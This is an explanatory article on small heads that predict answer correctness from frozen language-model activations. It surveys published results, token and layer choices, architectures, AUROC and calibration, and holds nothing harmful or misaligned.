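# Small heads that predict answer correctness from frozen language models, and why they can be undertrained

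## Frozen models, heads and correctness labels

A correctness head is a small classifier that estimates whether a language model has answered a question correctly. Its input is the internal values the model computes while answering, and training the head leaves the model unchanged. Developers use such heads to flag doubtful answers or to decide when a system should look something up before it replies. A head can perform poorly because its training set was too small, or for reasons that more data would not fix.

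### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Running the text through the model once is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, the text goes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, which many papers call its "hidden state".

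Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two models that each have 32 layers and produce an activation of 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. An activation can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it, so many methods store the activation at the last token of a question or answer, which can reflect the whole text.

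### Freezing the model and training the head

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during its training. Freezing a model means keeping all its weights fixed. A developer runs the frozen model on a set of questions, saves some of its activations, and labels them according to whether the model's answer was correct. The head is a separate, much smaller classifier, and only its weights change as it learns to predict these labels from the saved activations. It may be a single weighted sum or a network with a few million weights.

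The head takes very little compute to train. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs to 10,000 stored activations in under three minutes on a CPU. The whole study took roughly 160 hours on GPUs, most of it spent running the language models and collecting activations. Once the activations are stored, a developer can retrain a head repeatedly with almost no additional compute. Adding examples takes more work, because the model must generate at least one full answer for each and a person or program must mark it.

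Once trained, a head needs only the forward pass that the model runs anyway. A common alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) compared the two approaches in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, where the sampling methods drew ten extra answers per question. Another alternative is to have a separate model judge the answer. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) attached a head of about 5 million weights to frozen models of 1.7 to 20 billion weights. The head added a delay of 25 milliseconds whether the response limit was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while a judge model with 8 billion weights took 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer. However, Liu and colleagues found that repeated sampling predicted correctness better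 than their own detector on trivia questions that their model mostly answered correctly from memory.

A frozen model also gives the same answers with a head attached as without one. Azaria and Mitchell kept their models frozen partly because further training can damage performance on other tasks. Changing the weights would also change some answers, so the correctness labels for those answers would be out of date.

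### Two early papers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion weights to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, given only the question. For each question they drew 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The prediction came from an extra output on top of the model, which they called a value head.

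Researchers who study frozen models, including Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, count this work among their closest precursors, but its base model was not frozen: "we finetune the entire model along with the value head". Its results therefore show what a model can learn to predict about itself when all its weights are trained, but leave open how much a small head could have predicted from the original model.

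Azaria and Mitchell kept the language model fixed. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed each one to the model, and trained a small network on the activations from a single layer. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the network could not rely on facts about one topic, such as chemical elements. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of sentences correctly with OPT-6.7b, the older of their two models, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. The network was not simply memorising its training data, because when they shuffled the labels at random it fitted only 62.5% of that data, against 86.4% with the real labels.

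Such heads are now a standard method. Liu and colleagues call reading a frozen model's activations a standard method, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false model output, includes Azaria and Mitchell's method.

### One question from start to finish

The test sets of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues include the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" As the frozen model processes the question, the developer saves the activation at its last token from one chosen layer. The model then writes its answer. If it writes "United Kingdom", a script matches this to the reference answer and records the correctness label 1. "Ireland" would get the label 0. The saved activation and the label together make one training example.

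After some thousands of these, the developer fits the head. Write x for a question, M(x) for the model's answer and h(x) for the stored activation. The head is a function f that should satisfy

$$f(h(x)) \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(x) \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if } M(x) \text{ is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

In practice f returns a score on a scale, with higher scores for answers more likely to be right. Scoring a new question no longer requires the reference answer. The model runs, and the head turns one vector into one number, which is the estimate. In this set-up the estimate is available before the model has written a word. Other heads run after the answer is written and read its tokens too.

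Liu and colleagues report scores for a question that asks what gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel of that name. Working from memory, the model wrongly answered "Moonstone", and the detector scored the answer 0.57. The system accepted any answer that scored 0.6 or more, so it rejected this one by a margin of 0.03 and fetched a passage. The model then answered "Diamond", which scored 0.90. The detector combines activations with token probabilities and other internal signals, so these scores do not come from one stored vector.

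Kadavath and colleagues labelled answers to trivia questions by comparing strings of text, which is quick but can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. Liu and colleagues had a larger model judge each answer under three different sets of instructions and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed, which removed 2.3% of the examples. When they marked 100 items by hand, the human labels matched the model's on 98. That agreement is good, but the filter removes borderline answers that a deployed system would still have to score.

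A label also applies to only one model in one setting, so anyone who changes the model or the prompt has to make the labels again. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text, and found 650 trivia questions that only the first answered correctly and 826 that only the second did. Liu and colleagues' main model answered 29% of one test set correctly without supporting passages and about 78% with them.

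### Truth, faithfulness and stated confidence

Correctness has several near neighbours, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for another.

The sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" is false regardless of the model, whereas correctness concerns an answer that a particular model gave. When that answer amounts to a statement, it can also be judged true or false, but a head that does well on other people's sentences can do worse on the model's own. The accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, when they moved from their prepared sentences to 245 that OPT-6.7b had generated. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that this classifier, which was trained only on affirmative sentences, fails on negated ones, so it had learned something narrower than truth. A head that runs before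 any answer exists, like the one in the Hungerford example, has no statement to judge and can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right.

An answer is faithful if it follows from the passage the model was reading. A faithful answer can still be wrong if the passage was unhelpful. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Liu and colleagues found that adding passages lowered their model's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and that 45.1% of its wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage. A detector of unfaithful answers would be unlikely to flag these. A model can also answer correctly from memory when the passage offers no support. The literature uses "hallucination" for both unfaithful and incorrect answers, so it helps to check which kind a given detector was built to find.

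Another way to estimate correctness is to ask the model how sure it is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted each of their models for a confidence between 0 and 100%, and their heads did better than this baseline. Asking failed with OPT-6.7b, which never exceeded 52% accuracy when Azaria and Mitchell asked it outright whether a sentence was true. But Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated judgements from their largest models, provided the prompt contained some worked examples. Such answers are part of the model's output and depend on the wording of the request, whereas a head makes its prediction without one.

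The probability a model assigns to its own text is yet another quantity. OPT-6.7b assigned the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than it assigned a true sentence about water being essential, largely because the false sentence is shorter. Azaria and Mitchell's network, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, gave the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

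### AUROC by counting pairs

The usual measure of a correctness head is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the head gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Suppose a head scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones at 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs.

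| Correct answer's score | Against the incorrect answer at 0.6 | Against the incorrect answer at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right order | right order |
| 0.7 | right order | right order |
| 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, with m correct answers scored s₁ to sₘ and n incorrect answers scored t₁ to tₙ,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \Big),$$

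where the bracketed terms equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so that a tie counts as half. A head that scores at random gets 0.5 on average. A perfect one gets 1. A head that puts every pair the wrong way round gets 0, which is odd but useful, because reversing its scores would make it perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83. It also requires no cut-off between "accept" and "reject". This suits the heads of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose raw scores are positions along a line, not probabilities.

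### Calibration

A head is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking, and AUROC measures only ranking. After the halving above, the answers keep the same order, but the highest-scoring one now gets 0.45, and anyone who reads that score as a probability will discard the answer.

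Published results show this gap. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia alone and tested it on trivia and arithmetic. AUROC was higher on arithmetic (0.928) than on trivia (0.864), but the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was worse (0.194 against 0.151). The predictor ranked the arithmetic questions very well but assigned them poor probabilities, and it was mostly underconfident outside its training material. Ghasemabadi and Niu report a similar result for their head on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. AUROC was nearly the same on mathematics (0.85) and trivia (0.83), but the average difference between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.04 on mathematics and 0.17 on trivia.

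Poor calibration can make a decent head look weak. On the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, one of Azaria and Mitchell's networks had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% when scores above 0.5 counted as true. The networks classified around 70% of the sentences as true, but fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, 0.88, which raised accuracy on the remaining sentences to 71% without any retraining.

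Poorly calibrated probabilities are easy to correct. Liu and colleagues used a separate set of labelled answers to fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed rates of correctness and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. This can correct the probabilities, but not the order when an incorrect answer scores above a correct one. Raising a low AUROC therefore requires changing the head, its training data or the activations it takes as input.

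## How a correctness head is built and trained

To build a head, a developer chooses which tokens to read, which layer to read them from, which internal signals to use besides the activations, what kind of classifier to train and what loss to train it with. The developer has to choose the tokens and layers first, because adding one whose activations weren't saved means running the frozen model again.

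### Which tokens to read

The earliest position that can reflect the whole question is its last token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied heads at this position in six models and got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on TriviaQA. The heads seem to detect something close to confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" despite being asked for a specific answer format, and the heads generally scored those questions lower than ones the models attempted and got wrong.

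Part of this information is already in the wording of the question. The same researchers trained a classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the question alone. On trivia, this classifier did better than the head for five of the six models. But the head did better for every model on questions about cities and notable people, which neither was trained on. So the activations contain something about the model's own abilities that the wording lacks.

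A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which gives a head many more positions to read. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. Half came from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. A linear head that read the first four tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used only the length so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token never exceeded 0.59.

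Difficulty explains a good part of the 0.84. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a head that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would get an AUROC of about 0.77. David's head scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. The head therefore detects more than the difficulty group, but considerably less than you would expect from the 0.84. David also capped outputs at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so some of the "incorrect" labels probably mark solutions the model never finished.

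The head's AUROC falls at longer prefixes. David attributes the fall to selection rather than to the signal fading as the model reasons. Easy problems finish early, so the answers that continue past a few hundred tokens are mostly for hard problems. Within each difficulty group, the head's accuracy stays nearly constant.

Comparing this result with that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues doesn't show that the first few tokens of reasoning add anything to what a head can predict from the question alone. Their question-only heads scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but they trained those heads on trivia, whereas David trained on mathematics. When they trained a question-only head on each dataset separately, it did reasonably well on that same dataset.

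Heads trained by one team on one dataset give better evidence on position. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split long reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong, and merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbour. On MATH, a head that read the end of a chunk correctly classified 79% of these answers as right or wrong. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the head read a position a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at the halfway mark and 5 points lower just before the end. Most of the improvement came in the opening tenth and in the last stretch before the answer. Ending the reasoning once the head scored an intermediate answer highly saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

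In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) compared token positions in more detail by training a separate classifier for each of the first 32 and last 32 tokens of worked mathematical solutions, at each of five layers. Classifiers trained on the last tokens predicted correctness best, though those trained on the first few were still clearly better than chance. The team's finished head, LiLaVe, scores the last 16 tokens at all five layers and averages the 80 scores.

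Liu and colleagues blanked out the features from either the question or the answer tokens and retrained their detector. When the model answered from memory, removing the answer features lowered AUROC from 0.839 to 0.831 on questions like those in training, and from 0.874 to 0.842 on TriviaQA, which was not used in training. Removing the question features lowered AUROC by 0.002 on questions like those in training and raised it slightly on TriviaQA.

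The answer tokens therefore matter most, but removing them lowers the score only slightly because the question tokens contain much of the same information. Some features recorded at the question tokens also measure how strongly the answer attended to them, so the detector without answer tokens still uses some information about the answer. When the model had supporting passages, however, removing the question tokens lowered the score on Natural Questions slightly more (from 0.896 to 0.880) than removing the answer tokens did (to 0.884).

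### Which layer to read

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate head on every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones, using part of a set of 10,000 trivia questions for training and the rest for testing. AUROC was low in the early layers, rose towards the middle of the model and then levelled off. The best layer was usually between the midpoint and the end. The researchers kept these 10,000 questions out of all later tests. This matters because when many layers are compared on the same test set, the highest score is partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues likewise used separate validation questions to choose their layer, the 17th of Qwen3.5-9B.

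Piotrowski and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between layers. They tried five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the earliest being the 16th from the end. All five are therefore in the second half, where the curves of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are also fairly flat. Together, the results suggest that the exact layer matters little past the midpoint.

This makes the final layer a reasonable default. David used it, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Ghasemabadi and Niu chose it to save memory. David notes that middle layers might have given better results.

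A head can read every layer, but saving the activations takes a lot of storage. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) saved activations from all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B for up to 96 answer tokens, which takes about 25 megabytes per answer, or about 250 gigabytes for 10,000 answers. Saving a single token from a single layer takes about 8 kilobytes per answer, or 80 megabytes for 10,000.

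### Which signals to use

Most heads read only activations, but the same forward pass produces other numbers that a head can use. Liu and colleagues built their detector, which they call BEATRICE, from four families of signals:

- **Hidden states.** These are the activations at the chosen layer.
- **Token probabilities.** For each token, BEATRICE takes five numbers from the model's distribution over possible next tokens. They include the probability of the token it actually wrote and the gap between the two likeliest tokens.
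- **Layer contributions.** Each layer adds two vectors to the running activation. BEATRICE records how long each vector is and how far it pushes the model towards the token it wrote.
- **Attention.** While processing a token, the model draws information from earlier tokens and gives each one a weight. An attention map is the grid of these weights, with one row and one column per token. BEATRICE records how much weight flows between the question, the answer and any supporting passage, and how concentrated it is.

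Of the four families, the hidden states were by far the most accurate when used alone. To measure each family's influence on a trained encoder that combined several of them, Liu and colleagues replaced one family's values at a time with their averages. When the model answered from memory, replacing the hidden states reversed 38.5% of the decisions, and replacing any of the other three families reversed 12% or less.

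The attention signals favoured answers that appeared word for word in the supporting passage. This usually helped on the main test set, where 81% of the decisions that depended on attention were right. But when a wrong answer appeared in the passage, only 11% of these decisions were right. A head that uses attention can therefore become less reliable when the search system returns worse passages.

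### Linear heads

The simplest classifier is the difference-of-means head, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used throughout. It needs two averages: μ₁, the mean activation over correctly answered questions, and μ₀, the mean over incorrectly answered ones. The direction of the head is the difference between them, and the score of a new activation h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint:

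$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s(h) = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)\right)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with μ₁ = (4, 5) and μ₀ = (1, 1). Then w = μ₁ − μ₀ = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). An activation of (4, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.9, on the side of the correct answers. An activation of (2, 2) scores −1.1, on the side of the incorrect answers.

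The developer computes this head in one step, with no learning rate or stopping point, so too little optimisation is never a problem. Too few examples can still make the averages inaccurate. The head's weakness is that it ignores how much each number varies among answers of the same kind, so a number that fluctuates widely gets the same weight as a steady one if the gap between the averages is the same.

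Logistic regression can correct for this. It also computes a weighted sum, then converts the result to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The weights w and the offset b start at arbitrary values, and an optimiser adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss. With yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss over N examples is

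$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first part penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an answer is correct, predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while predicting 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The second part, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. Without this or a similar constraint, a head with 4,096 weights trained on only a few thousand examples can often fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

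David used an L2 penalty and, as a second safeguard, reduced each activation to at most 128 numbers with principal component analysis before fitting the head. This analysis keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. That left about 130 weights to fit on 1,200 training examples. However, this step can discard a direction that varies little overall but still separates right answers from wrong ones.

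### Small networks and decision trees

A linear head can only add up evidence. A small network can also respond to combinations, such as two numbers that indicate an error only when both are high. Zhang and colleagues used a network with one middle layer:

$$p = \sigma\big( W_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 \big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If h has 4,096 numbers and the middle layer has 64, the network has about 262,000 weights, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression.

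They tried many settings for each model and dataset, including having no middle layer, which makes the network a logistic regression. For many datasets they selected a network with no middle layer, and from this they infer that correctness is linearly encoded. Linear heads clearly did well on those datasets, but they weren't necessarily the most accurate, because the rule was to pick the smallest network among the ten settings with the best validation accuracy. With the best settings, AUROC for one 8-billion-weight reasoning model ranged from 0.67 on logic puzzles to 0.84 on MATH.

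Piotrowski and colleagues instead found in early experiments that gradient-boosted decision trees performed better and more consistently than either logistic regression or a small network. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Their classifier also receives the layer and token position as inputs, so one classifier can handle all 80 activations from an answer. The teams' results may differ because of this more varied input, the datasets, or how each team tuned its alternatives.

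Another reason Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept their head linear was to find out whether a single direction separates right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that a more flexible classifier might predict better.

### Loss weights and stopping

Strong models answer most questions correctly, so the training data often contain far fewer incorrect answers than correct ones. A head can then achieve a low loss by giving almost everything a high score. Zhang and colleagues counter this by changing the weight of the correct answers in the loss:

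$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ w \alpha \, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big].$$

Here w is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a setting they tune. With 900 correct answers, 100 incorrect ones and α = 1, each correct answer counts one ninth as much as an incorrect one, so the two groups have equal total weight. David and Salehmohamed and colleagues used similar weights.

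Salehmohamed and colleagues also adjusted the loss because their labels came from another language model and might be wrong. They used label smoothing, training towards 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0, which discourages extremely confident predictions.

Most of these teams set a generous maximum number of epochs, or passes through the training data, and stopped early when results on validation data no longer improved. Zhang and colleagues set the maximum at 200 epochs, Liu and colleagues at 60, and Salehmohamed and colleagues at 30. Ghasemabadi and Niu instead trained for exactly two epochs. A fixed schedule takes little compute, but if the validation score is still rising when it ends, the head is undertrained.

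### BEATRICE: combining four signals

Liu and colleagues trained on 30,000 questions, 10,000 from each of three datasets whose questions require combining several facts. They trained a separate encoder for each of the 15 possible combinations of four signal families. Each encoder processes its signals token by token, using a small convolutional network that combines each token with its neighbours. It then summarises the question, the answer and any supporting passage the model had, each separately, and outputs a probability.

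The final detector uses a few of the 15 encoders. A search adds one encoder at a time, choosing the one that most improves AUROC on validation questions, and stops when the next would add less than 0.0005. A small network then merges the selected encoders' outputs. For answers from memory, the search selected three encoders, all of which have the hidden states among their inputs, and the complete detector has 3.1 million weights.

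The table gives AUROC for answers from memory. The in-domain questions come from the three training datasets, and the other three columns cover datasets the detectors did not train on.

| Detector | In-domain | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Hidden-state encoder alone | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
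| Other three signals, without hidden states | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| One encoder with all four signals | 0.839 | 0.913 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| BEATRICE (three selected encoders) | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| All 15 encoders merged | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.875 |

Most of BEATRICE's in-domain advantage over Azaria and Mitchell's older network comes from an encoder that keeps the hidden states of different tokens separate. The version of the older network used in the comparison received the average of the hidden states over the tokens. The new encoder alone gains 0.039, and the other three signals add only 0.005 more.

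The extra signals help more on unfamiliar questions. On the same Natural Questions examples, the full detector beat the hidden-state encoder by 0.021, with a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.032. On in-domain questions, the difference was 0.007, and the lower end of the interval was zero.

The gain from merging is small even though each weaker signal correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state encoder misclassified. Each weaker signal also makes its own mistakes, and the merged detector has no reliable way to select the correct signal for a given answer.

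The search also helped little in-domain, where one encoder with all four signals did as well as the selected combination. It helped more on PopQA, where the selected combination was ahead by 0.011.

When the model had supporting passages, the search considered encoders trained on answers given with the passage and encoders trained on answers given without it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it kept one of the encoders trained without the passage, but for a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, nine of the ten best combinations contained no such encoder. A developer who changes models may therefore have to repeat the selection as well as the training.

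### Gnosis: reading the whole answer

Ghasemabadi and Niu's head, Gnosis, has about 5 million weights, slightly more than BEATRICE. It takes as input the final-layer activation of every token, along with attention maps from one layer in every five. To keep the amount of computation constant for long answers, it first compresses the activations to 192 positions and each attention map to a grid of 256 by 256.

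Gnosis then processes the two inputs separately. For the activations, convolutions pick up local patterns at several scales, and further layers compare distant positions with each other. For the attention maps, a small image-recognition network works alongside a set of fixed statistics, such as how widely attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. Each branch produces a short summary vector, and a final network g turns the pair into a probability:

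$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big( g([z_{\text{hidden}} ; z_{\text{attention}}]) \big).$$

The training set contains about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. The frozen model answers each mathematics problem twice and each trivia question once, which gives about 68,000 answers. Ghasemabadi and Niu remove those with no valid final answer, label the rest automatically, and train a separate head for each frozen model with ordinary cross-entropy. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20b, generating the answers and training the head took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost $25.

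They tested the heads on mathematics contests, 18,000 trivia questions held out of training, and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions from 14 subjects that was not used in training. The table shows AUROC for the smallest frozen model, Qwen3 1.7B. The final-token head follows the design of Zhang and colleagues, and the reward model is a separate language model trained to grade answers.

| Method | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
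|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token head | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis, attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Using attention alongside the hidden states does not help on trivia, where answers are short, but it does on mathematics, where the model writes long solutions. Across all five frozen models, Gnosis scored 0.85 to 0.97 on mathematics, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.83 on MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored higher than Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 to 0.87) and on gpt-oss-20b's mathematics (0.92 to 0.85).

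Gnosis also works on unfinished answers, even though it was trained only on complete ones. From the first 40% of a mathematics solution, it predicted correctness as well as the final-token head and the reward model did from the whole solution. A system could therefore abandon a solution that looks likely to fail, or pass the question to a stronger model.

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude from the 9-to-16-point gap over the final-token head that evidence of correctness is spread across the whole answer. That is plausible, but some of the gap could come from differences in how well each head was trained. Their tests also show that access to more tokens is not enough. When they replaced the hidden-state branch with a simple network that pools all the tokens into one vector, AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.92 to 0.82, below the final-token head's 0.86. Liu and colleagues found a small difference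 in the opposite direction on short factual answers, where Azaria and Mitchell's network scored 0.795 with the average over tokens and 0.787 with the last token alone. Averaging seems to do more damage in a long solution, where it can dilute a few informative tokens with thousands of routine ones.

Ghasemabadi and Niu found that widening the hidden-state branch of their correctness head from 2.6 million weights to 9.3 million left AUROC at 0.92, while narrowing it to 0.8 million lowered AUROC to 0.88.

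### Five architectures on the same activations

BEATRICE and Gnosis differ from their baselines in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much the architecture contributes. Salehmohamed and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training five kinds of head on the same LLaMA-2-7B activations, with the same optimiser settings and labels.

Their labels mark hallucination, meaning answers unfaithful to a given passage, rather than correctness. The model answered questions about a passage, and a judge model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, decided whether the passage supported each answer. Declining to answer counted as faithful when the passage didn't contain the answer. The exact figures may not apply to correctness heads, but the comparison still indicates what each kind of head can extract from the same data.

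The heads differ mainly in how much they average before classifying. The first column of figures is the mean AUROC from five-fold cross-validation on 10,500 answers, in which each fifth of the data is used once as the test set. The second comes from 5,000 separate answers.

| Head | How it reads the 32 layers and 96 token positions | Cross-validation | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | Averages everything into one vector | 0.756 | 0.744 |
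| Layer-wise network | Averages over tokens but keeps layers separate | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Token-wise cross-layer attention | Combines the layers at each token, then compares tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Hierarchical transformer | Compares tokens within each layer, then compares layers | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Full cross-layer transformer | Compares all layers and tokens together | 0.852 | 0.849 |

Keeping the layers separate adds about 0.04, and keeping the tokens separate too adds another 0.03 to 0.05. The two best heads rank in a different order in each column, and their difference in cross-validation is smaller than the variation between folds, so neither is clearly better. Speed is hardly a reason to avoid the larger heads, since the slowest took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while the language model needed more than 4 seconds to write one.

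Salehmohamed and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all five heads, which may have suited some better than others. But the pooled network fitted its training data well. It reached an AUROC of 0.953, the highest of the five, on the pool of answers that supplied those data, but 0.744 on the separate test. The hierarchical transformer scored 0.895 on the pool and 0.858 on the test. The pooled network had evidently fitted details of its training answers that did not recur in new ones, and more epochs on the same answers would be unlikely to fix that.

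## What an AUROC figure measures and what it hides

In many comparisons, heads differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC. Converting AUROC into a distance between the scores for correct and incorrect answers helps show whether such a gap is large.

### Two bell curves

Suppose a head's scores for correct answers follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and its scores for incorrect answers follow another of the same width, centred lower. Let D be the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. Now draw one correct answer with score S and one incorrect answer with score T. The difference S − T is also normal. Its mean is D, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The pair is in the right order when the difference is positive, so

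$$\text{AUROC} = P(S - T > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For D = 1 this is Φ(0.707) = 0.76, and for D = 2 it is Φ(1.414) = 0.92. If the two curves have different widths, D/√2 becomes the distance between the means divided by the square root of the summed variances, as *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves in a few lines.

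The last column of the table shows what each distance means for someone who sets the threshold to catch 80% of the errors.

| D | AUROC | Correct answers rejected along with 80% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2% |

A system that used a head with an AUROC of 0.76 to catch most errors would also discard nearly half of its correct answers.

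The same gain in AUROC also takes more separation near the top of the scale. D must grow by 0.24 to raise AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80, but by 0.51 to raise it from 0.90 to 0.95. For comparison, *Resolving power* (2023) fits two bell curves to the heights of men and women and gets an AUROC of 0.906, which means that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about nine times in ten.

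Real scores need not follow bell curves. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the two-normal model as by far the most common of its type, but AUROC doesn't depend on it. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) stresses that the pair-counting definition makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. In its example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, and fitting two normal curves gave 0.911. For a head, it is safer to count pairs and use the bell curves only for intuition. The curves fit especially poorly when a model makes several kinds of error and the head spots some much more easily than others.

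### The mix of errors in the test set

Suppose the incorrect answers fall into several kinds. Let πⱼ be the share of kind j, and let aⱼ be the AUROC the head would get if the test set contained all the correct answers but only the errors of kind j. To draw a random pair, pick the incorrect answer first. It is of kind j with probability πⱼ, and the pair is then in the right order with probability aⱼ. Summing over the kinds gives

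$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_j \pi_j \, a_j .$$

The overall AUROC is therefore an average of the AUROCs against each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. This is true of any head and any distribution of scores.

A head might have an AUROC of 0.95 at separating correct answers from wild guesses, but only 0.60 at separating them from common misconceptions. If the model's errors are half guesses and half misconceptions, the head's overall AUROC is 0.775. If a later test set has one guess for every nine misconceptions, the overall AUROC falls to 0.635, although the head separates each kind of error from correct answers as well as before.

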